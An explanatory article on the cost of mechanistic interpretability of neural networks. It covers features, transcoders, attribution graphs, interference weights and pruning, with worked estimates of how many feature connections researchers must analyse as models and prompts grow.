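# How depth and interactions between layers affect the cost of circuit analysis

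## What do features, circuits and explanation cost mean?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by working out what its internal parts compute. Researchers often compare the work to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. Olah's informal 2022 essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, develops the comparison. The network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) correspond to the program's binary code, and the activity inside the running network corresponds to the contents of the computer's memory. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a parameter sets how strongly one internal quantity affects a later one, so a researcher can interpret it only after interpreting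 both quantities.

Researchers have to find the meaningful units inside a network and work out how those units affect one another. How much of a large network they can hope to explain depends partly on whether the second task grows faster than the first as networks get larger.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a network that takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that McCormick (2025) and many others have analyzed, has 12 layers. Researchers call the running vector for each token the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. Because layers add to the stream instead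 of replacing it, a part of one layer can act directly on a part of any later layer. For example, the ninth layer can read what the second layer wrote.

Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens, and GPT-2 small has 12 of them per layer. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, called its attention pattern, and copies information from them in those proportions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one token at a time. It consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function (in the simplest version, negative sums become zero) and writes the result back to the stream.

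### From neurons to features

The neuron is the obvious unit to study, and in early image-recognition networks many neurons seemed to match something a person could name, such as a curve, but many others did not. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits the most famous example, an image-model neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

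The usual explanation is superposition. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic paper on which much later work builds, the model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Concepts that share neurons seldom interfere with each other because most concepts are absent from most text. On this account, a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of activity across many neurons. The word "feature" has come to mean a direction or unit that responds to one recognisable concept or pattern.

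To recover features, researchers train a second network to represent the model's internal activity as a combination of entries from a very large list, called a dictionary. A penalty during training keeps almost all of the entries at zero on any given token, and those with nonzero values are the active features. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. This average is called L0.

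Dictionaries come in two main designs. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce its input activity, whereas a transcoder learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Transcoders are better for studying connections because they replace the MLP's calculation. A researcher can then compute how much one feature contributes to another with multiplication and addition, without tracing the effect through a layer of nonlinear neurons. A per-layer transcoder writes only to the output of its own layer. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones.

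When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with their largest dictionary, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones where the model was more than 80% confident. For any single prompt, they add a correction that makes the outputs match exactly, but the correction has no interpretation.

Some researchers now doubt that dictionaries are necessary. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic network, the image classifier InceptionV1. Cammarata claims that later architectural improvements alone make 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and extends it to most neurons in language models of up to trillions of parameters. In *Datasets Determine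 the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) cites a supporting result from Goodfire, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's error by only 2.9%. However, testingthewaters cautions that nobody outside the leading laboratories can check whether this carries over to their unpublished architectures. If Cammarata is right, finding the units takes much less work, but researchers would still have to work out how the units combine.

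### Circuits and attribution graphs

A circuit is a part of the network's computation that accounts for some behaviour. It is drawn as a graph whose nodes are units inside the model and whose edges are the effects of one unit on another. The original definition, according to Ameisen and colleagues, took the nodes to be directions and the edges to be the weights between them, but many authors now use the word for almost any collection of components with measured effects.

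An attribution graph describes only one prompt and one output. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, the input tokens, the candidate outputs and the corrections for what the dictionary missed. Each edge is the direct effect of one node on a later one, calculated with attention patterns fixed at their values on that prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes such graphs as only partially revealing the steps a model takes to produce an output.

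Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with an invented acronym. They gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". The graph has three main routes, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each route, features that respond to the word strengthen features that promote its first letter in the right position, labeled "say D_", "say _A" and so on. These in turn strengthen a "say DAG" feature and the output itself. Other features register that the text is in the middle of an acronym. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads draw information from, which the method does not explain. To test the graph, they reversed the sign of chosen groups of features in the model. Reversing either the "Digital" group or the "Analytics" group weakened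 the "say DA_" features, as expected from the graph's edges.

Three separate features are active on the word "Digital" in this example, and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. Accurate labels for all three would not explain the output, which depends on the word beginning with D. The edges show this, because all three features promote the same later features. The researchers therefore merged the three into a supernode, a group that an analyst treats as a single node. The finished diagram is much simpler than the full graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Software prunes most of them before a person looks at the graph.

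### Three kinds of cost

"The cost of explaining a model" can mean computing time, the human time spent labelling features, or the human time spent working out how features combine. Published figures often don't separate the last two.

Computing time is the easiest explanation cost to measure. It covers training the dictionary and then calculating a graph for each prompt. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, would take roughly 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. The same dictionary can be reused for every later prompt, which spreads the training time across them.

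Labelling means deciding what a feature responds to, usually by reading the passages on which it is most active. The work grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, because each needs a label, but some features are much harder to label than others. Ameisen and colleagues found that the easiest to name were features that respond to particular words, common in early layers, and features that promote particular words, common in late layers. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and an analyst may have to look at what they connect to in order to name them. Mistakes happen even in arithmetic, where researchers can check a feature against every possible sum. Using text examples alone, the team mislabelled a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" as one for "sums ending in 5".

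In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured one reason depth makes labelling harder, using neurons instead of dictionary features. They sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, collected the passages that excited each neuron most, and traced how much of each response came from nearby words. The eight preceding tokens accounted for a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. In later layers, someone who reads just the words around the peak will often miss what caused it. Labelling therefore includes some of the work of tracing connections, so the two human costs are less separate than the definitions suggest.

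The remaining human cost, combining, is the time it takes to decide which features do the same job, which routes lead to the answer and which parts of the graph are irrelevant. In the acronym example, this means noticing that three features on "Digital" amount to one step. Arora and colleagues stress that much of the work remains after a researcher has found and verified a circuit, because someone still has to work out what each node does and whether the steps form a recognisable procedure. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* likewise generated its graphs by computer and then relied on human experts to derive the final circuit.

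Fully annotating an attribution graph takes one to two researcher-hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), which takes the figure from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. Neither figure separates the time spent reading features from the time spent following edges.

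Patel and colleagues' own system comes closer to separating them. It uses a language model to describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into supernodes. This cost about 5 cents for graphs of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for graphs of around 585, so the cost rose roughly in line with the number of features. That is expected, because the system sorts descriptions without considering how influence flows between features along the graph's edges. On questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, it found the intermediate step (Texas) in 97 of 100 cases. On arithmetic, its groups were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier research had established. A method whose cost grows only with the number of features may therefore give a partial explanation, which is good enough when the descriptions nearly reveal the answer.

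### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that the effort needed to explain a model grows with the number of interacting pairs of features across its layers, not just with the number of features. Two features in different layers interact when the earlier one directly affects the later one on text the model actually processes. The definition specifies such text because almost any two features in different layers have some fixed weight between them, but many pairs never act together.

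Suppose a model has N features and E connections between pairs of features, and that labelling a feature takes effort a on average and understanding a connection takes effort b. The total effort is then aN + bE, or N(a + bk), where k = E/N is the number of connections per feature. If k stays constant as models grow, total effort grows in proportion to N, and connections only add a fixed amount of effort per feature. Connections become a separate scaling variable only if k changes with model size.

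The gap between those cases is large. Take a small model with 10,000 features and 20 connections per feature, or 200,000 connections in all, and compare it with a model that has a hundred times as many features. At 20 connections each, the larger model has 20 million connections, and a month spent on the connections of the small model becomes a little over eight years. If the connections per feature also rise a hundredfold, the total is 2 billion, and the same month becomes more than eight centuries. (These are invented numbers, and the sum assumes that every connection is equally hard to understand, which is doubtful for a step deep in a long chain.)

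N can also mean either the number of feature nodes in the graph for a single prompt, perhaps a few dozen after pruning, or the size of the whole model's dictionary, which runs to millions. Ameisen and colleagues say the field's long-term goal is a set of interpretable units whose connections hold on every input, and that an attribution graph falls short of this because it is valid for only one prompt. Even if each prompt took little work to explain, explaining the whole model could still take a lot.

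The choice of variable matters most to people who extrapolate, because much of the detailed evidence comes from small models. *Interpretability in the Wild* traced how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and presented the result as a sign that such work might scale to larger models and harder tasks. Yet the circuit for this one narrow behaviour involves over two dozen of the model's 144 attention heads, and the paper does not attempt to explain the MLPs, as *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, points out. To extrapolate from this circuit to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, a forecaster has to multiply by some measure of relative size. Parameters, features and connections are all candidates, and the GPT-2 result does not show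 which to use.

Prompt length complicates the choice further. The few hours that Anthropic reports are for prompts of tens of words, while current models reason over thousands. A longer prompt doesn't change the model or its dictionary, but it adds active features at every new token and more possible interactions between features at different tokens.

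## How many connections between features are possible, and how many are used?

Total explanation effort, N(a + bk), depends on k, the number of connections per feature. The number of possible connections limits k. Suppose a dictionary has n features in each of L layers, so that N = nL. A feature can directly affect only features in later layers. There are L(L−1)/2 pairs of layers, each with n² possible connections, so the dictionary has n²L(L−1)/2 possible connections in total.

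Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionary has 10 million features spread over 17 layers of an 18-layer model, because one layer has no MLP. That makes about 588,000 features per layer and 136 pairs of layers, or roughly 47 trillion possible connections, which would take about 1.5 million years to inspect at one second each.

The number of possible connections depends almost entirely on N, the total number of features. Replacing n with N/L turns the formula into N²(L−1)/(2L), which is half the square of N, reduced by a fraction 1/L. With 17 layers the reduction is about 6%. Spreading the same 10 million features over 100 layers would raise the count by only 5%, so depth hardly matters here, though it matters far more to the number of multi-step routes through a network. Extrapolating from possible connections is therefore nearly the same as extrapolating from the square of the number of features.

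The number of possible connections also reflects the dictionary more than the model. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of 300,000 to 10 million features on the same 18-layer model, so the number of possible connections ranged from about 42 billion to 47 trillion, a factor of 1,100.

If every possible connection mattered, the large dictionary would have 4.7 million connections per feature, and k would grow in proportion to N. If a feature typically interacts with a few dozen others regardless of dictionary size, k is constant. Both cases have the same possible connections, so distinguishing them requires counting the connections the model uses.

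### What an edge measures

In an attribution graph, the edge from a source feature to a target feature is the source's activation, a, multiplied by a weight, w:

edge = a × w

If the source has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The edges into a target add up to its total input, and the target becomes active if that total passes a threshold. A source with zero activation contributes nothing, whatever its weight, so a weight alone shows only what one feature would do to another if the first were active.

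The weight of a connection between two features has two parts. The first comes from the direct path through the residual stream of a single token. It is the dot product of the target's input direction with the sum of the output directions that a cross-layer source feature writes to the layers before the target. This virtual weight, V, is the same on every prompt. The second part comes from paths through attention heads, which copy what the source wrote into later tokens. It depends on the attention patterns, so it changes from prompt to prompt. Researchers who want a map of the whole model usually start from virtual weights because these are fixed.

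### Weights between features that never meet

Nearly all of the 47 trillion pairs have some virtual weight. The residual stream typically has a few thousand dimensions, so it has room for only a few thousand directions at right angles to one another. Millions of features share it, so their directions overlap, and any overlap between one feature's output direction and another's input direction produces a weight. If the two features never act together, the weight has no effect on what the model does, and researchers call it an interference weight.

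Interference is hard to ignore because it produces large weights as well as small ones. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear relation to games. They also sampled 1,000 features, computed the virtual weights on all their connections and recorded which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Among the smallest weights, often fewer than 10% of pairs were ever active together. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together.

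Ameisen and colleagues call this result suggestive, partly because more text might contain the rare passages on which a pair that looks unused does fire. With 88 active features per token out of 10 million, an average feature fires on about one token in 114,000, or roughly 1,300 times in 150 million tokens. It fires alongside 87 others each time, so it can fire with at most about 115,000 different features, or around 1% of the dictionary. In a sample of this size, about 99% of possible connections would look unused at the level of single tokens, whatever the model does on other text.

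A count of shared activity will also classify a working connection with a negative weight as unused if the source suppresses its target every time, because the two will never be active together.

### Correcting for co-activation

One remedy is to scale each virtual weight by how much the two features act together. Expected residual attribution, or ERA, multiplies V by the source's average activation over a large body of text, counting it as zero wherever the target is inactive. The result is the average strength of the direct, same-token part of the edge. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer a second version, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

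TWERA = V × mean(a_s × a_t) / mean(a_t)

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and the target. Suppose a target has a virtual weight of 10 from feature P and 0.5 from feature Q. P is never active when the target is, so its TWERA is 10 × 0 = 0. Q has an activation of 2 whenever the target is active, so its TWERA is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and Q now ranks above P. When Ameisen and colleagues reordered the games feature's connections by TWERA, links to another game-name feature and to one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, and many unrelated ones dropped out.

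The correction can go too far. TWERA gives high scores to many extremely small virtual weights, so a connection's apparent importance depends more on the statistics of the text and less on the model's own weights. Two features may occur in the same passages without either having much effect on the other. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the scores depend on which dataset a researcher uses to measure co-activation, which makes them less reliable as a description of the model's weights. Neither ERA nor TWERA handles suppression well. In Anthropic's larger model Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. When the suppression is complete, the product of the two activations is always zero, and so is the score.

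Another approach is to study only the features that matter for a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues kept the features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit addition prompts, and could interpret most of the connections among them, though the resulting map covers only addition. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on these problems, which still allows about 4 million pairs.

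### Testing which weights matter

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied networks small enough that they knew which connections should exist. In the simplest, 100 features have to pass through a bottleneck of 20 numbers and come out unchanged. The task needs only 100 connections, one from each feature to itself, but the trained network has 10,000 virtual weights. The bottleneck forces many of the other 9,900 away from zero, producing interference weights. To test a weight, they removed it and checked whether the network's error rose. They also trained a second network from a different random start. The useful weights were positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

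In a harder version, with 128 features and a bottleneck of 16 numbers, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so a cut-off based on size alone would keep some interfering weights and remove some useful ones.

Removing weights one at a time isn't practical for a large model, because the number of tests grows with the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues say dictionaries already have tens of millions of features and worry that researchers may eventually need billions. They compared indicators that take less compute, including the size of a weight, how often it has any effect, and attribution scores like those above. The indicators looked much more promising for choosing the weights that reduce error most than for finding every useful weight. They call their note very preliminary.

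It also leaves open whether interference weights are safe to ignore. According to one hypothesis, they contribute to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. Features that never act together on ordinary text might do so on such inputs, in which case a count based on ordinary text would be too low.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the same test to a trained one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They listed every virtual weight connecting its input tokens, token positions, 4,096 transcoder features and possible output tokens. The total was 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of parameters.

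The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict a final "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

Turner and colleagues then estimated how much each weight changes the model's output and removed those with the least effect. Removing 70% of the weights raised the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats, but the remaining 30% of 331 million is still about 100 million connections in a one-layer model. Removing 85% raised the error by less than 0.1 nats. For comparison, the complete model's error is 3.38 nats, and guessing at random would give 8.32. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% reduced the error on average, most of them only slightly. The team estimated that about 2.4% of all the weights would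 account for 90% of the total benefit and 13.6% would account for 99%. This estimate adds up the benefits of single weights and doesn't include the effect of removing many at once.

These results allow a rough calculation of k. This description of the model has 13,312 units, so the full list contains about 25,000 connections per unit. The 30% that remain after the first cut make about 7,500 per unit, and the 2.4% that provide most of the benefit make about 600. The number of connections per feature therefore varies more than tenfold, depending on how much of the model's performance an explanation has to cover. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of units would need far fewer connections, and they don't expect better filtering of the current connections to help much.

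### Does use grow with model size?

We can't tell from a single tiny model whether k changes as models grow. The most direct comparison across sizes comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which reports on 75 circuits from five models in Pythia, a family of open language models that EleutherAI trained at different sizes. The units in these circuits are whole attention heads and MLPs, which are much coarser than features. The share of all possible edges that the circuits include falls from 30.9% in Pythia-70m (about 70 million parameters) to 2.8% in Pythia-1.4b (1.4 billion), although it is larger in Pythia-1b than in the smaller Pythia-410m.

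If each unit uses a constant number of connections k on average, the share of possible connections in use will fall as models grow, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of units. To check whether k is constant, one can calculate it for each model by multiplying the share by the number of earlier–later pairs of heads and MLPs and dividing by the number of units.

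| Model | Heads and MLPs | Share of edges in the circuits | Approximate edges per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 54 | 30.9% | 7 |
| Pythia-410m | 408 | 4.4% | 9 |
| Pythia-1b | 144 | 9.1% | 6 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 408 | 2.8% | 5 or 6 |

The share varies elevenfold, but the number of edges per unit stays between about 5 and 9 and doesn't rise with size. It also accounts for the exception. Pythia-1b has more parameters than Pythia-410m, but it has fewer layers and fewer heads per layer, so it has far fewer units to connect. (Some methods split the input of each head into three kinds, which would raise all the estimates by a similar factor.)

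Most edges in these circuits skip at least one layer, 62.2% in the 6-layer Pythia-70m and 88.7% in the 24-layer Pythia-410m. If the edges were spread at random over all pairs of layers, about 67% and 92% would skip a layer, respectively. The actual figures are close, so it makes sense to count all pairs of layers and not just neighbouring ones.

The comparison is only indirect evidence about features. A head in a larger model may do more jobs, which would hide extra connections inside it, and the behaviour studied is narrow. Which edges count as part of a circuit also depends on the researchers' method. Even so, the results provide no evidence that the number of connections per unit rises with model size.

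### Counting the edges for one prompt

An attribution graph avoids most of the interference problem because it includes only features that are active on a given prompt. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was the main reason Anthropic's team turned to single-prompt graphs. The graph can still have many edges. In a prompt of T tokens with K active features per token, spread evenly over L layers, a feature can affect features in later layers at its own token or at later tokens. There are T(T+1)/2 ways to choose the source and target tokens, and each choice gives K²(L−1)/(2L) pairs of features in which the source is in an earlier layer than the target.

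A ten-token prompt with 88 active features per token and 17 layers has 55 × 3,644, or about 200,000, edges between features. Connections from the input tokens and from the corrections for what the dictionary missed add about 44,000 more. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token. If that model also has 17 layers, a ten-token prompt has about 1.4 million edges between features. Anthropic has not published the model's number of layers, but with more than 17 the total would still be at most 1.5 million.

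Real dictionaries spread their active features unevenly across layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's 36-layer open model. Their method keeps exactly 360 features active per token, and training determines which layers they come from. Layers averaged 10 active features, ranging from 0.9 in the last layer to 14.4 in the sixteenth. An uneven spread always produces fewer cross-layer pairs than an even one, because features in the same layer can't connect. For a range like this, the difference is at most about 1%, so the simple estimate is good enough.

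Prompt length makes a much bigger difference.

| Tokens in the prompt | Active features (88 per token) | Edges between features | Edges per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 880 | 200,000 | 230 |
| 20 | 1,760 | 770,000 | 430 |
| 100 | 8,800 | 18 million | 2,100 |
| 1,000 | 88,000 | 1.8 billion | 21,000 |

The number of features grows in proportion to prompt length and the number of edges grows with its square, so longer prompts have more edges per feature. By this count, edges scale differently from features, but prompt length drives the growth in both. The table includes every edge before pruning, however weak, so it measures the full computation rather than the amount a person has to read.

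The formula does not include dictionary size. L0 stayed roughly constant as Ameisen and colleagues enlarged the dictionary for the 18-layer model. A graph for a given prompt would therefore have had about as many edges with the largest dictionary as with the smallest, even though the number of possible connections grew 1,100-fold.

### Researchers choose L0

The number of edges per prompt also grows with the square of L0, the number of active features per token, so going from 88 to 235 multiplies it by about seven. Unlike the number of layers, L0 depends partly on the researchers' target, so this increase doesn't by itself show that larger models have denser connections. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for values in the low hundreds because early trials at that level gave graphs they could interpret.

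Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) made a similar choice in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which used ready-made dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Several dictionaries exist for each part of that model, and they differ mainly in L0. For each part, the team picked the one with an L0 closest to 100, following the practice of Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features.

Training can also miss the intended L0. One of Zhuo and colleagues' dictionaries keeps a feature at zero unless its input passes a learned threshold, as Ameisen and colleagues' dictionaries do. This design controls L0 only indirectly, through a penalty during training. Zhuo and colleagues used a penalty that fades as L0 nears its target. They aimed for 360 and got 452. That overshoot alone would add nearly 60% to the number of edges in every graph.

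Haiku's training does hint that the number of edges can grow with dictionary size. For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues used the same penalty on active features for every dictionary size. For Haiku, they had to increase the penalty as the dictionaries grew, because L0 would otherwise have risen, which would have added edges to the graphs. Haiku's largest dictionary also reproduces the model less accurately, with an error of 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model, despite having more active features per token. Matching the 18-layer model's accuracy would probably take an even higher L0 or an even larger dictionary.

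Experiments by Zhuo and colleagues show how L0, the number of active features, can substitute for dictionary size. With a fixed dictionary, they varied L0 from 180 to 720 and found that each doubling reduced the variation that the dictionary fails to reproduce by about 9%. The gains followed a smooth curve with no point at which adding active features stopped helping, so the data show no natural value of L0. In separate experiments with L0 fixed at 360, doubling the dictionary reduced the unexplained variation by about 11%. Getting the same improvement from L0 alone would require multiplying it by about 2.3, which would multiply the edges in each graph by about 5.5. Doubling the dictionary would leave the number of edges in each graph unchanged but give researchers twice as many features to label.

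## How are attribution graphs cut down to a readable size?

Before pruning, a ten-token prompt on the 18-layer model gives about 880 active features and roughly 244,000 edges, or nearly 280 edges per feature, which is too many to read. The software of Ameisen and colleagues ranks the nodes by their influence on the output, removes the lowest-ranked ones and then does the same with the edges. The number of connections per feature, k, measured from a finished graph therefore depends partly on the ranking rule and on where the software stops pruning.

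### Scoring nodes by influence

Edges in the raw graph can be positive or negative and vary widely in size, so the algorithm first normalizes them. It divides the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges entering the same node, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. For example, if an output receives an edge of 6 from feature c, −3 from feature a and 1 from feature b, the absolute values add up to 10, and the normalized edges are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

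These shares form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A records only direct effects, but a feature can also act through other features. The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it, and multiplying A by itself adds up all the two-edge paths between each pair of nodes. A³ does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. The total over all lengths is the influence matrix:

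B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Edges run only forwards through the model, so the series ends after finitely many terms, and the formula on the right gives the sum in one step.

To complete the small example, suppose token e is the only input to a and b, and c takes 0.75 of its input from a and 0.25 from b. Each node then has the following influence on the output.

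| Node | Paths of one edge | Paths of two edges | Paths of three edges | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| a | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.75 |
| c | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| b | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 |

Feature a has half of c's direct effect on the output, but it ranks higher because it also supplies most of c's input. In a real graph, the model usually has more than one plausible next token, so the software includes enough candidate tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten, and weights each node's influence on a candidate by that candidate's probability.

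Ameisen and colleagues tested the ranking on 20 prompts by switching off each feature in turn and measuring how much the model's output changed. Influence predicted the change best, followed by the direct edge to the output and then the feature's activation. They also compared each feature's influence on later features with the effect of switching it off, and the rank correlation was 0.72 (1 would mean that the two orderings agree exactly). Influence is therefore a reasonable guide to which features can be removed, though it will misjudge some.

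### Where the cut falls

The influences in the small graph add up to 2.6. If the nodes are ranked from most to least influential, e accounts for 38% of the total, e and a for 67%, and e, a and c for 90%. The published algorithm keeps nodes in this order as long as their combined share does not exceed a threshold. A threshold of 0.95 drops b. The default of 0.8 also drops c, which provides 60% of the output's direct input.

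The total influence is 2.6 rather than 1 because a path counts once for every node it passes through. Keeping 80% of the influence therefore doesn't mean explaining 80% of the output, and Ameisen and colleagues offer that interpretation only as a very rough approximation.

After removing nodes, the software repeats the calculation on the remaining ones. It scores each edge by multiplying the edge's share of its target's input by the target's influence, then keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total. In the small graph, removing b leaves a as c's only input. The weakest of the four remaining edges, which runs directly from a to the output, has 12.5% of the total, so all four are needed to reach 98%.

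With these defaults, pruning typically leaves a real graph with about 10% of its nodes and 0.2% of its edges. A larger share of edges is lost, even though the edge threshold is much more generous, because removing a node also removes every edge attached to it. If 10% of nodes survive and edges are spread fairly evenly, only about 1% of edges still have both ends. The edge threshold then reduces that 1% to 0.2%.

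These factors would reduce the ten-token example to about 90 features and 490 edges, or between five and six edges per feature instead of 280. The reduction depends on prompt length, and many graphs stay much larger. Ameisen and colleagues write that pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, but elsewhere they give the typical size as hundreds of features and thousands of edges. A graph with 300 nodes and 10,000 edges has about 33 edges per node.

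### How much of the explanation is left

Two scores measure how much a pruned graph still explains. Both count removed nodes as error nodes, which are the corrections for what the dictionary missed. The completeness score is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes.

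In the small graph without b, feature a still gets all its input from known sources, c gets 75%, and the output gets 90%. Completeness, the average of these shares weighted by influence, is 0.89. Replacement is 0.75 because the lost paths through b carried a quarter of the influence from e. Removing c as well lowers completeness to 0.46 and replacement to 0.30.

The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because a single error anywhere on a path disqualifies the whole path. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report completeness scores of 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Paths are longer with per-layer transcoders, so errors can enter at more points.

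The same paper shows the effect of the threshold on a single acronym prompt.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 12 points of completeness. The next 82 nodes add 13 points, and the 99 after that add only 4. The largest graph has nearly nine times as many nodes as the smallest, but 79 times as many possible connections (about 27,700, up from 351). Most of the extra work needed to gain the last few points of completeness may therefore be in analyzing edges.

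### The same method on an image model

The most detailed published statistics on pruning come from an image generator. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the method to FLUX.1[schnell], an open model that turns a text prompt into a picture over several steps and processes text and image in two connected streams. Each graph uses per-layer transcoders to trace the causes of a single internal feature at one position and one step, rather than of a whole picture.

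A feature can be active at many of the 1,024 image positions, so the team first merged all the copies of each feature into one node. They then pruned the text and image streams separately, using the same thresholds of 80% and 98%, because a single ranking could have removed one stream from whole layers. The table gives the median sizes for 51 graphs that trace image features and 35 that trace text features. Edges per node is the median number of edges divided by the median number of nodes.

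| Stage | Image: nodes | Image: edges | Edges per node | Text: nodes | Text: edges | Edges per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 10,356 | 1,442,714 | 139 | 4,092 | 1,302,581 | 318 |
| Positions merged | 900 | 272,805 | 303 | 1,010 | 421,750 | 418 |
| Pruned | 310 | 16,297 | 53 | 493 | 61,240 | 124 |

Merging copies reduces the number of nodes but raises the number of edges per node, because each merged node keeps the connections of all its copies. Pruning then lowers the number of edges per node, but it is still about 10 times (image) and 22 times (text) the five or six calculated for a short prompt on the 18-layer model. The two methods use the same thresholds but differ in most other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the models. For example, Mazur and colleagues never prune error nodes, because removing them would hide how much the dictionary missed.

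Text graphs start with fewer nodes than image graphs but have more after pruning. Mazur and colleagues explain that a few features carry most of the influence in the image stream, so the running total reaches 80% quickly. Influence is spread more evenly in the text stream, so it takes more features to reach 80%. The number of features kept at a fixed threshold can therefore show how concentrated a computation is.

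They also measured where each traced feature's direct input comes from after pruning. Features still in the graph supply 84% of this input for text features but only 46% for image features, which get another 30% from error nodes. Pruning removed about 6% of the input for text features and 4% for image features, so for image features the dictionary's errors leave much more of the input unexplained than pruning does. These figures cover only the last step into the traced feature, not losses further back.

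### Choosing the number of features directly

With a threshold, the share of influence is fixed and the number of nodes varies. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) instead keeps a set number of features per prompt, from 50 to 800. Its method compares a prompt with an altered version of it. For each feature at each token, the method multiplies the change in activation by what the feature writes to every later layer. It then estimates how much each of those writes matters to the output and adds up the estimates to get the feature's score. The method ranks only features and has no separate step for edges.

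They tested it on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Faithfulness here is the share of the full model's preference for the correct name that the chosen features recover.

| Features kept per prompt | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Even 200 features recover only about half of the behaviour on a task that involves a single name. Chen and colleagues say they focus on budgets of up to 200 features because people find circuits with 400 or more harder to understand, but they give no measurements of this.

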